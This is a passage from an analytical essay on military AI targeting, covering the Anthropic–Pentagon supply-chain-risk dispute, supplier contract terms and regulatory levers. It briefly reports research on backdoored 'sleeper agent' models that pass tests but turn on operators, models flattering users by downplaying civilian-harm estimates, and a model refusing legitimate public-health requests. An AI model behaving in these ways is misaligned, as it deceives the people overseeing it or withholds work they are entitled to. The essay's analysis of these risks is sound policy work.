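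The Pentagon must also report civilian casualties to Congress every year. For 2025 it acknowledged 153 deaths, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but the figure excluded everyone killed in the boat strikes. Such totals depend heavily on whom the department counts as a civilian and which operations it includes.

Impeachment is the most severe sanction Congress has against a defence secretary. A resolution by Thomas Massie, a Republican, listed eight counts against Hegseth, mostly over the war in Iran, and cited the reported cuts to the civilian-harm office before the Minab school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth called the effort "sabotage". On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, stopping it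 for the time being (Kime, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*, 2026). Removing him would have taken a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Impeachment can hold a leader to account for policy, such as cutting the staff who check targets, but it is unsuited to deciding who mislabelled a building.

Committee investigations suit that task better. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Smith in line to chair House Armed Services, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A committee majority can issue subpoenas. The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would also seek to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. If Central Command kept the software logs, a committee could use them and the report to find out who dismissed the warnings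 about old data and what the approving officer saw.

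## What can the supplier of a general-purpose model control?

The company that trained the language model inside a targeting system would not normally have the logs that a congressional committee might demand. It sold a model for general use, another company built that model into a military product, and an armed force chose the task. When an officer approves a strike, the model's developer may not know the target, or even that its model was used.

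### From developer to integrator to armed force

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model on a large amount of text and tests it on many kinds of task. An integrator such as Palantir connects the model to databases and maps, writes its standing instructions and designs the screen. The armed force supplies the secret data and sets the purpose, which it can change without asking either company for new software. For example, a unit that used the model on Monday to summarise fuel deliveries can use it on Tuesday to summarise the evidence for targeting a building.

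Even a developer that could read every prompt might not notice when a customer starts using its model for targeting, because a request to summarise six reports on a building could come from a repair crew or from officers planning to bomb it.

The best public record of what a supplier can see comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that the government did not dispute. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of Anthropic models for national-security customers, through the platforms of partner companies. After handing over a model, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it.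 Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

On a classified network, the usual division is roughly as follows, though contracts vary:

| | Developer | Integrator | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | How it trained the model, and the results of general tests | The data connections, instructions and screens around the model | The target, the intelligence and the officer's decision |
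| Can change | The next version of the model | The instructions, connections and display | The task, the time for review, and which version to install |
| Often cannot see | Prompts, answers and strikes | Whether the intelligence in a database is true | The training data, and why the model gave an answer |

The developer still influences the model's answers through training. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warns that a model may give users the answers they want, for example by playing down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed this tendency in experiments, though the memo gives no case from a real targeting system. Such a fault would originate with the developer, but only the armed force can read the files where it would appear.

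### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. While the limits were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

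That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform, and the department asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

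Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin observed that these threats were at odds, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on it.

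Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this wider ban.

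The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court. Michael had written a four-page memo to justify the designation, claiming that the restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped the second claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version before delivery.

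Lin blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She saw no evidence that open insistence on contract terms would lead to sabotage. But she held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

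The other case, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

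Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is plausible for the definition of a supply chain risk, since the two laws differ. The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, because Lin found illegal retaliation and the appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim.

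The Pentagon's technical worry has some basis. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally in tests but act against their operators under particular conditions. Some research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, so the tests that the Pentagon runs on every new Claude model might miss it. But tests might also miss it in models from any other developer. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors', so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

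On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling stretches a law about hostile foreign actors to presumptively cover every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

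As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision, and the designation under § 4713 remained in force. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it on its work, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The Justice Department also told Lin's court that the § 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

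Michael described the company's restrictions more broadly on CNBC that day, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Neither is among the two limits in the court record, and he may have been thinking of the company's ordinary commercial terms. The difference matters because a ban on battlefield management would cover much of decision support, almost none of which falls under a ban on autonomous warfare.

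### Who should decide what the model is for?

The case for the government starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, and argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It added that a supplier's power to withhold technology, alter it or attach conditions can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

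A company also lacks the classified information that might show why a use is necessary. Michael said in a court declaration that an exception Anthropic had offered would require the department to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. A ship's crew under attack from dozens of drones could not wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but the example shows why a commander would dislike even a narrow condition.

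One argument for Anthropic's position is that a maker often knows best how its product fails. Amodei told the department that the limits reflected how Claude behaved and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Aircraft makers set a maximum take-off weight for similar reasons, and air forces do not treat this as interference. A company may also decline to sell a product for a task it expects the product to do badly, particularly when the people at risk are not its customers.

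The reliability argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than it supports the limit on surveillance. The Pentagon can test how well Claude identifies targets, and better results would be a reason to relax the limit on autonomous warfare. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is mainly a political question, and a software company has no special authority to answer it.

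A company's refusal also matters less when the government has several adequate suppliers. It comes much closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to if only one good model runs on the classified network in the middle of a war. The immediate stakes may have been small in this case, since NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

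### The terms of other suppliers

Other large suppliers have accepted versions of the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth required in January, though outsiders have seen only parts of the contracts.

OpenAI published some of its contract language at the end of February. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but the department may not use the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction mostly repeats existing rules, but OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen it. The company also said it would keep its models in the cloud and run its own safety software there, which could give it more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo, but he had just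 lost his own contract while OpenAI, a competitor, had won one.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon permits use for "any lawful government purpose". Under the agreement, the Pentagon reportedly should not use the model for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. Because the clause mentions target selection, it might cover some decision support. But "appropriate" is as vague there as in Directive 3000.09, and Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations.

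xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses without similar conditions. Meta took a different route with its Llama models, which anyone can download. The licence prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. A force that has downloaded such a model can run and retrain it without any further contact with Meta.

The Pentagon's replacements for Claude include "military-tuned" models, according to Vincent. Tuning may help a model handle military language better, but the developer's published tests do not cover the tuned version, which needs its own accreditation.

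### Why a ban on autonomous weapons leaves decision support untouched

A ban on fully autonomous weapons in a supplier's contract has the same gap as the one in the draft UN text, because a human approval that takes a few seconds and adds nothing satisfies it. Such an approval is also consistent with Hegseth's statement to senators, quoted by Lyngaas, that "we follow the law and humans make decisions."

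In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, a researcher in international law, argues that human approval can be a "nominal input". Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, for example, depends on what that person is doing at the time. Software that turns data into finished target profiles removes the context an officer needs to judge this. In her view, pointing to the human in the loop gives these systems undeserved legitimacy. She does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to decide who or what is a lawful target.

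Her distinction is useful, but she overstates it when she says target profiles prevent officers from understanding the situation. A profile may link to the original images and intercepts, and an analyst with time to open them can recover much of the context. A person who approves a strike also has legal duties that a weapon does not, even if a hurried approval makes them hard to carry out.

Anthropic did not claim its limits covered decision support. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and its terms allowed the intelligence analysis that targeting depends on. Claude's reported use in Maven would therefore have complied with both limits.

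A supplier could write a stricter term that forbids an attack on any target the model nominated unless an analyst has first examined the original evidence and recorded a reason for accepting the target. But the supplier could not see whether anyone complied, and the Pentagon would probably consider the term more intrusive than the ones it rejected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead propose adding similar duties to Directive 3000.09. A named person would answer for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and operators would carefully review every such target at each stage. The government would then set the rule for its own forces, which avoids the objection about unelected companies.

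### What public law adds

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for military AI, and national security is the responsibility of the member states.

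Whether the Act covers a dual-use system depends on the word "exclusively". The Act does not cover an image-analysis tool that a company builds only for an army. If the company sells the same tool to both armies and police forces, the Act covers it, according to the preamble, but does not prevent the army from using it for military purposes. An army's system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for policing.

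The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires a developer that offers one commercially in the EU to document it and tell integrators about its capabilities and limits, whether or not an army is among its customers. An integrator that builds a targeting product can read this information, but the Act does not require the integrator to test or document that product. The information may also describe the commercial model rather than the version the army runs.

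Export controls cover dual-use goods, software and technology that cross a border. Governments agree on lists of items that need a licence, and EU authorities can also require one for an unlisted item meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers) of the most powerful closed models. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. US controls generally do not cover published weights.

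A government can use export licensing to block a sale or attach conditions to it. But it can rarely monitor how officers use the model once a foreign force has installed it on its own network. Export controls also do not limit an American force that uses an American model at home.

Procurement conditions go further, because the buyer controls both the contract and the system. Hegseth used them to remove suppliers' limits, and Congress or a later secretary could use them to add duties. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only decision-support models that resist manipulation, reliably follow their operators' intent and, possibly, leave a readable record of their reasoning. Such a record would help an investigator only if it showed how the model actually reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. Section 1533 of the defence act for 2026 already requires a Pentagon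 team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

The weakness of procurement rules is that the department enforces them against itself. If it waives a test to get a model sooner, the supplier has little reason to complain.

### What each lever can enforce

| Supplier's lever | What it can do | What it cannot do |
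|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Give the supplier grounds to sue or end the contract | Reveal a breach on a network the supplier cannot see |
| Technical limits | Make the model refuse some requests without anyone watching | Tell whether an officer reviewed the evidence before approving |
| Documentation | State what the supplier tested, and how often the model failed | Make an officer read it or stay within the tested uses |
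| Update notices | Warn of a fault and offer a corrected version | Install the correction or find the files that the fault affected |
| Withdrawal | Stop new versions and support | Remove a copy that already runs on a classified network |

Technical limits are the only control a supplier has that works without the customer's cooperation, but they are crude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that Anthropic and its partners resolved. A model that refused every request about explosives would likewise obstruct an officer trying to work out how to keep a blast away from a school. A force with access to the weights can also train many refusals out of a model.

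Update notices may prevent more mistakes than usage limits, though they get less attention. Suppose a supplier finds that its model sometimes reads 3 February as 2 March, making a report about a building look a month newer than it is. The supplier can warn the integrator, which can warn the armed force. Only the force can search its approved target files for the error. A contract should therefore name someone on each side who must receive such a warning, and set a deadline for a reply. The supplier also has a reason to send the warning, because disclosing a known danger can help it in court.

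Withdrawing the model is the slowest form of control a supplier has. On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that ended on 1 September. On 11 September, Vincent reported that the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other models by October. The litigation may have complicated the change, but the Pentagon had full access to its own networks throughout, which a supplier trying to withdraw its model would not have.
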